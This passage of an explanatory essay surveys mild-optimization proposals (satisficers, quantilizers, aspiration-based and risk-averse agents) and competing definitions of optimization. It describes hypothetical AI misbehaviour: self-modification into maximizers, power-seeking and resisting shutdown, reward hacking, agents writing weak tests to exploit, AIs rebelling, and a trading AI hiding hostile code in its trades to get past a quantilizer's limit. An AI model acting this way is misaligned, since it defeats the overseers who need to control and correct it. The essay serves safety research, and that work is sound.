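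Sally knows that she would accept the 9 paperclips, since they meet her target. Before the toss, she therefore expects 8.5, which is below her target. She switches to being a maximizer because she would then take the 10 instead of the 9, which raises her overall expectation to 9.

| Formula | Sally stays as she is | Sally becomes a maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| min(E[x], 9) | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 |
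| E[min(x, 9)] | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5 |

The tenth paperclip is worth nothing to a capped maximizer, so it gets 8.5 either way and has no reason to change. Simon's satisficer would find that nothing guarantees 9 paperclips, so it would have to look for another game or lower its aspiration level to 8.

The example works, but it relies on Sally's target being the highest expected number of paperclips that anyone could get from the show, which only the best possible strategy reaches. The optimal threshold of Shinriki and colleagues is similar, since only the best slot machine can pass it. With a target of 8.5, Sally could have stayed as she was.

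The example also assumes that after winning the toss, Sally will take the first acceptable prize, as a search satisficer would. For an expected-utility satisficer, 9 and 10 are both acceptable, and the definition doesn't determine which she will take. If she chose between them at random, she would expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 8.75 overall, which is still below her target. But if she could commit before the show to refusing the 9, she would reach her target without rewriting herself. Armstrong accepted this point and added it to his post, remarking that satisficers who choose whole strategies in advance would often behave as maximizers anyway. Another commenter replied that they would still differ from maximizers whenever several strategies reached the target.

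### What is left when we remove the word

Part of the thread reads like an example of Chalmers's method of elimination. One commenter complained that Armstrong had given his satisficer a maximizer's utility function and then acted surprised when it became a maximizer. The commenter said a proper satisficer would have its satisfaction built into the utility function. Armstrong answered that such an agent was just a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and that they were now having a "linguistic debate". Satisficers as the commenter defined them are already maximizers, while Armstrong's tend to become maximizers. The commenter agreed, and they ended by discussing better names.

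Armstrong and the commenter may have agreed too quickly. The commenter had proposed a utility of 9 if E(paperclips) is at least 9, and of E(paperclips) otherwise. Both treated this as a capped maximizer, but read literally it is min(E[x], 9), the formula for Armstrong's own satisficer. An agent that followed it would still rate the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble as highly as nine certain paperclips, and would still switch on the game show. They were right that they had been using one word for two kinds of agent, but they matched the formula to the wrong kind.

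If we stop using the words "satisficer" and "maximizer" and describe the agents by their formulas, the disagreement about which agent is the real satisficer disappears. The remaining questions are mostly factual: how hard it is for a system to rewrite itself compared with doing the task it was given, whether it will consider rewriting itself before it finds a more ordinary plan, and whether it can reach its target without rewriting itself.

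One commenter in the thread thought the main danger was that a system with a modest target might build a helper to gather resources for it, and that the helper might carry on after the target had been met. The ban would not prevent this, because the system could build the helper without changing itself.

### How far a capped maximizer will go for one pink car

Armstrong's argument gives no reason for a capped maximizer to rewrite itself, but such an agent may still be unsafe. Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, so we might expect the AI to paint one car and stop.

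But the AI can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, because the paint might peel or the camera might be faulty. If painting one car gives a 0.999 probability of success, and painting a few more and posting guards around them gives 0.9999, the second plan has the higher expected utility. The gain is only 0.0009, but the utility function doesn't penalize the extra cars or guards. The AI would take further precautions for even smaller gains, and could end up using everything within reach to protect one pink car. In the thread, Armstrong expected much the same of an agent that wants exactly nine paperclips.

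One remedy is to subtract a penalty for the AI's efforts from its utility. If the penalty for using the guards is 0.001, the AI won't use them for a gain of 0.0009. It would then stop early, but it would still be maximizing, and it would have an incentive to use any resources its designers forgot to penalize.

An expected-utility satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could paint one car and stop, since 0.999 is above the threshold. It could also choose the plan with the guards, or one even more likely to succeed, because those are above it too.

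### Too many acceptable plans

By 2015 Armstrong, still using the expected-utility sense, thought that this freedom was the real problem with satisficers, rather than their supposed wish to become maximizers. He imagined an agent with a target of 0.5 that can reach it by pressing a button to make a single paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else, but it could also rewrite itself as a maximizer of almost anything, or write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, provided that the button still got pressed. The definition of a satisficer doesn't limit it to the minimum required, even though we imagine satisficers that way. A similar gap in Slote's rule allowed Bob to be shot.

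Adding an upper limit to the target would remove some of this freedom. A commenter in the 2011 thread suggested an agent that scores 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent has a reason not to become a maximizer if doing so would lead to thousands of paperclips. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) considers agents of this general type, which can prefer a lower expected utility to a higher one. They are not satisficers in his 2011 sense, for which more utility was always acceptable. They are reflectively stable, meaning they tend to keep their own way of deciding, at least when the alternative is becoming a maximizer. But they can still do something drastic. The commenter's agent would score 1 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 paperclips, because the expected number is still 10.

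Another approach is to specify how the agent chooses among the acceptable options. Alex Turner's *Satisficers Tend To Seek Power* (2021) uses an agent that picks at random from the options whose expected utility reaches the threshold. (A quantilizer also picks at random, but from the top fraction of a trusted set of actions.) Turner's result relies on there usually being more ways to reach a target with power than without it, and doesn't require the agent to modify itself.

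Suppose a robot has four possible futures. It is switched off in one and stays on in the other three, doing something different in each. If only one future is good enough and we have no idea which, there is a three in four chance that the robot has to stay on to reach it. If two are good enough, there are six possible pairs. In three of these pairs the robot stays on in both futures, and in the other three it stays on in only one. If it picks at random between the two good enough futures, it stays on three-quarters of the time, averaged over the six pairs.

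Turner proved a general version of this. When one choice leaves many more outcomes open than another, a satisficer is at least as likely to make the first choice as the second under most ways of rearranging the utilities among the outcomes. The same holds for many other decision rules, as long as changing the utilities can change the agent's target.

This result is a count of possible utility functions, so it doesn't show which ones developers will give their systems. If they gave the robot a goal it could reach only by being switched off, it would switch off. The result also doesn't apply directly to Simon's satisficer, which takes the first acceptable option it finds. If its designers made sure it always looked at "switch off" first, it would take that option whenever being off was good enough, no matter how many other futures were also acceptable.

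## What does "mild optimization" mean, and do the proposals aim at the same thing?

*Mild optimization* is the desired property of achieving a task without searching for ever more extreme ways to do it. An AI with this property would paint one car pink and stop, unlike the capped maximizer in the last section. Researchers have suggested more than a dozen other names, including "lenient optimization", "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation". Several later projects call it "soft optimization".

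People want a mild optimizer to have two other properties as well. A *limited task* is a goal that the AI can fully achieve with modest effort. The capped maximizer had such a goal but still took ever more precautions. A *low-impact* AI tries to change little else in the world while it does its job. But it might try extremely hard to eliminate its side effects, and exploit some flaw in how its designers measured them. Mildness alone isn't enough either, because an AI might stumble on an easy plan with a huge side effect, such as turning the galaxy pink.

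The definition of mild optimization specifies a role, as Chalmers recommends, and leaves open which mechanisms could fill it. Researchers have proposed several, which limit different things: how long the AI searches, how far it strays from normal behaviour, what result it aims for, or how much it cares about very high stakes.

### A hundred plans

In a simple example, an AI can choose among a hundred plans, and a trusted human would be equally likely to pick any of them. The AI ranks the plans by a proxy utility. Ninety plans score 0.5 and nine score 0.9. The last one scores 1.0, but it causes 1,000 units of harm that the score leaves out.

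A maximizer picks the last plan and incurs the full cost of 1,000. An AI that copies the human by picking a plan at random has an expected cost of 1,000/100 = 10 and an average score of 0.541.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between the two called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a trusted base distribution that gives each action a probability, such as how likely a human would be to take it. It then sorts the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks among those at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

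With q = 0.1, a quantilizer picks at random from the ten best plans. Its average score is 0.91. It has a one-in-ten chance of picking the bad plan, so its expected cost is 100.

Taylor proved a limit on this cost that doesn't require anyone to know what the hidden cost is. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before:

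Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting on the base distribution. In the example, the limit is 10/0.1 = 100, and the quantilizer reaches it because all of the hidden cost lies in the top tenth.

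No other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution, and all the hidden harm lay in that action, the rule's expected harm would exceed the limit. So a rule that is safe wherever the harm lies must keep each action within 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer gets the most utility within those limits by using the best actions as often as they allow.

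This guarantee may not be very comforting. If we measure scores and costs in the same units, the quantilizer in the example gains 0.369 over copying the human and adds 90 to the expected cost. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple from a heap with one rotten one in it, which is safe enough if the heap is large. But it asks where trusted distributions would come from, and warns that optimizing more will seem to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.05 in the example raises the average score from 0.91 to 0.92 and doubles the cost. At q = 0.01, the score is a perfect 1.0 and the cost is 1,000.

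Repeated decisions also cause problems. Suppose a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Another computer records the trades as 0s and 1s and, after a million minutes, runs them as a program. The AI could spell out the code of a hostile AI while making each trade at most twice as likely as the coin toss would, but the whole sequence would be up to 2^1,000,000 times as likely. Applying q to whole policies instead of single trades would prevent this, but there are usually far too many possible policies to search.

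Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee is useful if actions can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden harms are limited, either copying or maximizing has a better guarantee. If both are unlimited, only copying has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games whose score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play and beat the score-maximizing agents in all three games. They did worse than plain imitation of the humans in two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory gave them a guarantee. They clearly beat imitation only in a game about a hopping robot, with q = 0.01. The paper's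 abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but only the maximizing baselines did worse in every game.

### Sampling that leans towards utility

A smoother way to stay near a base distribution is to keep every action available and make the better ones more likely:

Q(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(U(a)/τ)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and τ sets how strongly the sampling favors high utility. As τ approaches zero, the sampling becomes maximizing. Developers do something similar when they train language models on human feedback, since they usually reward high scores and penalize drift from the original model. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* counts this as a form of soft optimization, but treats it as a baseline to improve on.

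With τ = 0.1, the bad plan in the example has a probability of about 0.2, for an expected cost of 203. If the proxy were more flawed and scored the bad plan 2.0 instead of 1.0, tilted sampling would pick it almost every time, and the expected cost would be nearly 1,000. The quantilizer's expected cost would stay at 100, because a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the plans, not the size of the gaps between their scores. That seems an advantage when the highest scores are the most likely to be mistakes.

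Another common method is *best-of-N* sampling, where a language model writes N answers and a second model picks the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, so the expected cost is at most N times the original cost. With ten draws from the hundred plans, the expected cost is about 96. Best-of-N therefore closely resembles a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still describes it as vulnerable to reward hacking, where answers get high scores without being good, because the scoring model is reliable only on typical answers. The paper proposes lowering the scores of unusual answers.

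### Aiming at a target

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes agents that don't maximize a score. The user gives the agent an *aspiration set*, the acceptable values for the expected totals of some measurements. In one example, the agent must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent first calculates a range of totals it could achieve from each situation. At each step it chooses an action, at random if necessary, so that the expected totals stay acceptable, and then works out a new target for the next step. If its model of the world is correct and the aspiration is achievable, it is guaranteed to meet the aspiration on average.

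SatisfIA, a research project on such agents, contrasts this with satisficing. A satisficer aims for *at least* a certain amount and would accept the maximum, while the simplest aspiration-based agent aims for an expected total *equal* to its target.

An agent can meet its target on average and still cause a disaster. SatisfIA describes an agent that must restore the Earth's temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could do so in expectation by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In a more everyday case, an agent wants four apples from a market that sells them in packs of three. If it buys one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3, it gets four apples on average but never exactly four.

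In the example with a hundred plans, an agent can meet an aspiration of 0.85 at no cost by choosing a 0.9 plan with probability 7/8 and a 0.5 plan otherwise. It can also choose the bad plan with probability 0.7 and a 0.5 plan otherwise, which meets the same aspiration at an expected cost of 700. The SatisfIA project aims to use this freedom of choice by adding general safety criteria, such as preferring plans that change less of the world. Whether these criteria would avoid the hidden cost depends on what the cost is.

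### Caring less about high stakes

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes making AIs risk-averse about the resources they control, so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. It recommends a utility function of the form

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01 per dollar, $40 for certain has a utility of 0.33, while an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.32. The AI takes the $40.

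The main purpose is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of winning the universe if it rebels, and will get nothing if it fails. Its utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If it thinks we are 51% likely to honour a promised payment, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally would have to be offered more than half the universe.

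This works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, which Forethought concedes may not be true of extremely powerful AIs. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because the AI might choose a theft of $10 that is nearly certain to succeed over a larger payment that might not arrive.

A risk-averse AI of this kind is still a maximizer. It would still choose the bad plan in the example, because any utility function that rises with the score ranks the highest-scoring plan first. A reader of Forethought's newsletter hoped that diminishing utility would stop AIs from using up the world's resources to make sure they had finished a task. The pink-car AI in the last section suggests otherwise, because it had no use for a second car but still sought guards for the first.

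| Design | What it limits | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Nothing | 1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | How much likelier any action can become than it normally is | 100 |
| Tilted sampling, τ = 0.1 | Average distance from normal behaviour | 203 |
| Search satisficer, threshold 0.85, random draws | How long it searches | 100 |
| Expected-utility satisficer, threshold 0.85 | Nothing above the threshold | 0 to 1,000 |
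| Aspiration of 0.85 | The target | 0 to 700 |
| Risk-averse maximizer | The value of very high stakes | 1,000 |

### Is a quantilizer a satisficer?

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing. But it also says that building a maximizer can be a very good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. These claims are consistent once we distinguish two of the senses of "satisficing" given in the last section.

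Suppose a search satisficer draws from the hundred plans at random, with a threshold of 0.85. It rejects every 0.5 plan and stops at the first of the other ten. Each of those ten is equally likely to come up first, so the satisficer behaves exactly like the quantilizer with q = 0.1 and has the same expected cost of 100. Kolb notes that, in general, sampling from a base distribution until something reaches a threshold is a way to quantilize. The matching q is the chance that a single draw from the base distribution reaches the threshold.

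An expected-utility satisficer has no such rule for choosing among acceptable plans. It may choose a harmless 0.9 plan or the bad one, so its expected cost in the table could be anything from 0 to 1,000. Building a maximizer counts as an acceptable plan for this kind of satisficer.

Even the search satisficer matches the quantilizer only while the options stay the same. If nine more 0.5 plans replaced the nine good plans, the search satisficer would keep drawing until it found the bad plan, and incur 1,000. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 would still pick the bad plan only one time in ten. A fixed threshold guarantees a good score however rare good scores are, but it doesn't limit the departure from normal behaviour, as a fixed q does even when the score is poor. Simon's satisficer falls between the two, since it would lower its aspiration level after enough draws fell short of it. *Reinforcement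 Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies a quantilizing agent with a fixed threshold, lists as an open question how such an agent could adjust the threshold as it learns.

### Reflective stability

A mild optimizer might hand its work to something that isn't mild. Lazy people hand off work too, and a sufficiently capable person might find it easier to build a powerful AI than to finish a tedious job. The central difficulty for mild optimization is therefore arguably *reflective stability*, a design's tendency to keep its way of making decisions even when it could change itself or build successors.

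An expected-utility satisficer lacks this stability. Forbidding it to rewrite itself would not be enough, because at many points in ordinary planning, taking the best option on a list is as easy as taking a random good one. An AI can also set up optimizing processes outside itself, and it would be hard to write a rule that forbids the dangerous ones but allows harmless ones such as a thermostat.

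A quantilizer does better if its base distribution makes such moves rare. If the chance of building a maximizer is one in a million under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will build one at most one time in 100,000, however high the maximizer's expected utility. The protection is weaker for things people do often. Engineers run optimizing software every day, so doing that would not be rare in a base distribution drawn from their behaviour.

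An aspiration-based agent that aims for an expected utility of exactly 0.85 has a reason not to hand everything over to a maximizer, which would overshoot. But it could build a maximizer with probability 0.7, do something mediocre otherwise, and still meet its target on average. SatisfIA proposes that programmers write the decision procedure by hand instead of letting it emerge from training. That would make the agent's procedure predictable, but the safety criteria would still have to stop it from building an agent with a different one.

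Forethought thinks the risk-averse preferences it proposes are reflectively stable. That is plausible, because an agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to keep its utility function. But an agent that kept these preferences would still be a maximizer, though a cautious one, so their stability would not make it a mild optimizer.

### Does mildness cost too much?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes satisficers and quantilizers as unlikely to be cost-effective, because they restrict all of an agent's planning. It defines a quantilizer as choosing at random from the top percentile of actions by expected value. This definition omits the trusted base distribution, without which Taylor's guarantee means little.

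The worry about performance still seems right for difficult tasks. If the base distribution succeeds with probability s, a quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q. A quantilizer that reliably does something people manage once in a million attempts therefore needs a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a million times the normal cost. On easier tasks, the loss in performance can be small. The quantilizer in the example loses only 0.09 of the maximizer's score.

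DeepMind's judgement is a prediction, and its document reports no measurements of the cost. According to the document, most of the designs in its section on limited optimization have not been tested in frontier systems. The exception is *myopic* training, which limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan. An overseer rewards each step for looking sensible, and the training ignores what happens later. In one experiment, this stopped language model agents from writing weak tests for their own code and then exploiting them.

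The replies have been indirect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers cannot find out in advance at what point more optimization becomes harmful, and that they could not undo a loss of control, so general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. If that is right, a large loss of performance may be worth accepting, but it would also be very hard to know which q is safe.

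Forethought argues that risk-averse AIs could be about as useful as other AIs. For example, many hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, but their bonuses lead them to take more risks with the fund's. An employer could similarly use pay to reward a risk-averse AI for taking the risks the employer wants. This answers the objection about lost usefulness, but for risk aversion, which doesn't restrict planning.

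A different objection is that maximizing is not the main problem. An AI whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips could still fight anyone who might switch it off before it finished.

### Training and testing

A co-author of the Forethought report, replying to a comment on the newsletter, said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. When q is 0.1, a developer can sample many actions and choose at random from the best tenth, but this becomes too slow when q is one in a million. Kolb proposes adapting the tilted sampling method by capping the score at a threshold, so that the agent gains nothing from exceeding it. The result approximates a quantilizer when the agent fully controls what happens. When luck also affects the outcome, the agent cannot simply choose a good one, and the method needs further changes.

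Some recent work on language models uses the same terms with different meanings. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a "satisficing" method that maximizes one objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above a threshold. The paper leaves open whether this reduces over-optimization. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), "risk-averse" training means improving a model's worst answers, and is unrelated to the strength of the model's preference for money or computing power.

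In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested risk aversion in Forethought's sense. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to behave as if they were always given the description. The models then chose between gambles. The correct choice was the one an agent with α = 0.01 would make, so a model could fail by taking too much or too little risk.

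When the test's format was changed, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the original format chose correctly 46% to 57% of the time. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the character-trained version of the larger model was too cautious on every question close to the borderline. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. The money was imaginary, so the experiment measures the models' stated preferences between gambles. It doesn't test whether a model would turn down a real chance to seize resources.

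## What counts as optimization?

A mild optimizer should optimize less than an ordinary one, but researchers disagree about what optimization is. Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematics of agents, writes in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition, although people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it. Most of the definitions below were attempts to fix a problem with an earlier one.

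### Finding the best element

In mathematics, optimizing means finding the best of the available options. Someone specifies an objective function f, which scores each option, and a set X of options that meet the constraints. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) writes the problem as

Optimize f(x), for x in X

For example, suppose X is the set of positive numbers and we want the x in X with the lowest score f(x) = (x² − 2)². The score is never negative and is zero only at x = √2, so the answer is √2.

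A computer can find the minimum of a function f by gradient descent: it starts from a guess, measures the slope of f at that point, takes a small step downhill and repeats. It could also use algebra, or guess correctly the first time. The mathematical definition of optimization covers the problem and its answer, whatever the method. It wasn't meant for deciding whether an animal, a company or an AI is optimizing.

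### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky wanted to measure how strongly a mind steers the world without having to know how it works. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks the possible outcomes by the mind's preferences. He then asks how likely an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have been if nothing had been optimizing. If that probability is P, then

optimization power = log₂(1/P) bits

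An outcome as good as the best 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits of optimization, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For someone who wants heads, ten heads in a row from a fair coin is such an outcome. If the coin normally lands heads nine times in ten, the same result counts as only 1.5 bits. The measure therefore needs a baseline as well as a ranking of outcomes, and the answer can change a lot with the baseline.

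Yudkowsky's measure ignores how the outcome came about. A commenter pointed out that climbing the only hill in a landscape and finding the highest of many hills can score the same number of bits, though the second seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that he was measuring the size of the target, not the effort of hitting it. Another commenter noted that a high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. For example, if we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence that there wasn't one.

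Yudkowsky also saw that we don't need preferences to explain a coin that always lands heads. He added the test that we should call something an optimizer only if doing so predicts its behaviour better than a simpler mechanical description does. A chess program passes if we can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

### Bottle caps and livers

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan worried that engineers might train a network without noticing that it had learned to optimize for something they didn't intend. He wanted a definition that people could check against a program's code before running it. Yudkowsky's test is little help with this, because anyone who has the code can work out the program's behaviour mechanically.

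*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system, or with something random in its place. By that standard, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle. Filan, who credits the example to Abram Demski, thinks the cap is just a rigid object that somebody designed. Yudkowsky's test would exclude the cap, so Filan adds a second example, the liver, which is hard to describe simply. Without a liver, a person would die and stop earning money, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing its owner's bank balance.

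These definitions can also exclude real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo stands behind, unnoticed, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or disappears. Filan's side would be more likely to win without Filan, yet Filan is choosing moves to win. One commenter replied that a player who only wanted that side to win should let Shin play, but that seems unfair to a player who doesn't know Shin is there.

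### Search on the inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) instead defines an optimizer by its internal workings. On this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar things for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, however well it holds water in, because it doesn't search.

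*Risks from Learned Optimization* describes the danger that a trained network might pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible networks for one that scores well on the *base objective*. The network it finds might also be an optimizer, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimizer*, with its own *mesa-objective*. Suppose engineers reward a network for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. The network might learn to look for routes to doors or routes to red things. Both would work in training, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, a network that had learned to look for red things would skilfully find its way to the furniture.

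Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer could infer from what the system does. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, though it may be just to do whatever the brick does. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search makes a system's objectives more coherent than the brick's, but add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan knew of no definition that would let people check for optimization without running the system.

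### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski objected that the search definition left out some powerful systems, and divided optimization into two kinds. A *selection* process tries options, gets a score for each and eventually outputs one, so trying a bad option does no harm. A *control* process gets only one attempt, and each action affects which actions are available later.

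Gradient descent is a selection process, whereas a heat-seeking missile is a control process. The missile may contain a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by a formula instead of comparing plans. If so, Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer, even though it can be very good at hitting aircraft.

We can measure how strongly a selection process optimizes by comparing its output with a randomly chosen option. A controller doesn't produce a list of options, so we have to imagine what else might have happened. It may not have a written objective either.

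Many systems do both selection and control. A chess program gets one attempt at each game, but it chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. Demski suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, but admitted some confusion about this.

### A small target from many starting points

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as a single system. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, despite disturbances along the way. If someone removes a few walls from a half-built house at night, the builders will replace them in the morning. If someone overwrites the current guess in a program that is computing the square root of two, the program will still find the answer.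 Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest.

The capped bottle isn't an optimizing system because its basin is no larger than its target. The cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back water that is outside. For the liver example, Flint thinks we should ask whether the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, rather than which organ is doing the optimizing.

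Flint describes optimizing systems by their robustness (how much disturbance they can absorb), their duality (how clearly one part acts on another) and their retargetability (whether a tiny change can give them a new target). A robot that moves a vase has high duality, and changing a few memory cells can make it put the vase somewhere else. A tree can grow back after someone cuts through its trunk, but changing its target would mean changing the genes in all its cells.

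The definition is close to that of an attractor in mathematics, so it includes a ball rolling into a valley. It also depends on change over time. A program that solves an equation in one algebraic step has no intermediate guess to disturb, so it may not count even though it solves the same problem as gradient descent.

### Compression and rankings

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) restates Flint's and Yudkowsky's idea in terms of information. A model M gives each state x of the world a probability P(x | M). The most efficient code for M uses −log₂ P(x | M) bits to describe x, so likelier states get shorter descriptions. Optimizing means changing the world so that its average description in this code gets shorter. If the model gives a finished house a probability of 1/2 and a pile of timber a probability of 1/1,024, building the house from the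 timber shortens the description from 10 bits to 1.

On Wentworth's measure, more optimization means that fewer bits are needed on average to describe the state of the world using a model M. The model specifies the target, while Yudkowsky's probabilities describe a world without optimization. For any utility function U over a finite set of states, we can choose M so that P(x | M) ∝ 2^U(x). Shortening the average description is then the same as raising expected utility.

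Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) defines optimization using only a ranking of states and a prior probability for each. It measures progress as the increase in Yudkowsky's bits from start to end. A ball that rolls from the middle of the ranking (1 bit) to the top 1 in 1,024 (10 bits) has gained 9 bits. The ranking doesn't have to reflect anyone's preferences. Altair counts the ball's movement as optimization and treats agents as a more dangerous special case.

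If an observer can choose any ranking, they can put whatever happened at the top, which would make everything an optimizer. Altair acknowledged this problem and thought another draft had solved it. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises a different problem, that a ranking doesn't show how much better one state is than another, so moving up one place might mean saving a minute or saving a million lives.

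"Optimization power" has two meanings. Yudkowsky used it for the total amount of optimization, measured in bits, but Dovetail's *Optimization* defines it as optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. A system that achieves 10 bits in a year and one that achieves 10 bits in a second have the same power in Yudkowsky's sense, but the slower system has far less in Dovetail's.

### Six cases

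| Definition | Objective inside the system? | Search? | Separate optimizer? | Baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best element | No, the problem supplies it | No | No | No |
| Yudkowsky | No, but it needs preferences to rank outcomes | No | Yes, a mind or process | Yes |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demski's selection | Needs a score for each option | Yes | Yes | Only to measure it |
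| Demski's control | No | No | Yes | Only to measure it |
| Flint | No | No | No | No |
| Wentworth | No, the observer supplies a model | No | No | Only the earlier state |
| Altair | No, the observer supplies a ranking | No | No | Yes |

The next table applies the definitions to six systems. Some verdicts come from the people who proposed the definitions, and the rest follow from what they wrote. "Bits alone" uses Yudkowsky's formula without his test for simpler explanations.

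| Definition | Ball in a bowl | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Gradient descent | Chess program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best element | Yes | No | Roughly | Yes | Roughly | Sometimes |
| Bits alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bits with Yudkowsky's test | No | No | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Depends on the task |
| Hubinger and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
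| Demski | Neither kind | Neither kind | Control | Selection | Both | Control |
| Flint | Yes, weakly | No | Yes, with its room | Yes | Yes, against weaker players | Depends on the setup |
| Wentworth, Altair | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model or ranking |

All the definitions include gradient descent and, at least roughly, the chess program, so researchers who have these examples in mind could use the word "optimization" for years without noticing that they disagree about what it means.

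A ball rolling in a bowl reaches the lowest point from many starting places, which is enough to count as optimization for Flint and Altair. It fails Yudkowsky's test because "it rolls downhill" is a good explanation of its behavior. Hubinger et al. and Demski exclude it because it doesn't search or sense anything.

Only the bits-alone criterion counts the bottle cap as a case of optimization, because water is much more likely to stay in a capped bottle than in an open one. Wentworth and Altair don't count it, because they compare the bottle with its own earlier state, and it hasn't changed. They could still say that the person who screwed on the cap was optimizing.

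A metal-strip thermostat is a controller because it senses the temperature and corrects it. It returns the room to the set temperature after someone opens a window, so Flint would count the thermostat and the room together as an optimizing system. But the metal strip doesn't compare options.

The language model is the hardest case. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it always picks the most likely next token, it finds a best element, but developers often have it choose partly at random. A readable recipe is extremely unlikely among random strings of letters, so producing one counts as many bits of optimization. Writing is also a control process, because the model can't take back a token it has written. Flint says a network that identifies faces in a single pass isn't an optimizing system. A language model that keeps running tests and repairing its code probably is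 one, since it would also repair a line that somebody else broke. Whether the model is an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on what happens inside it.

### Looking for search inside trained networks

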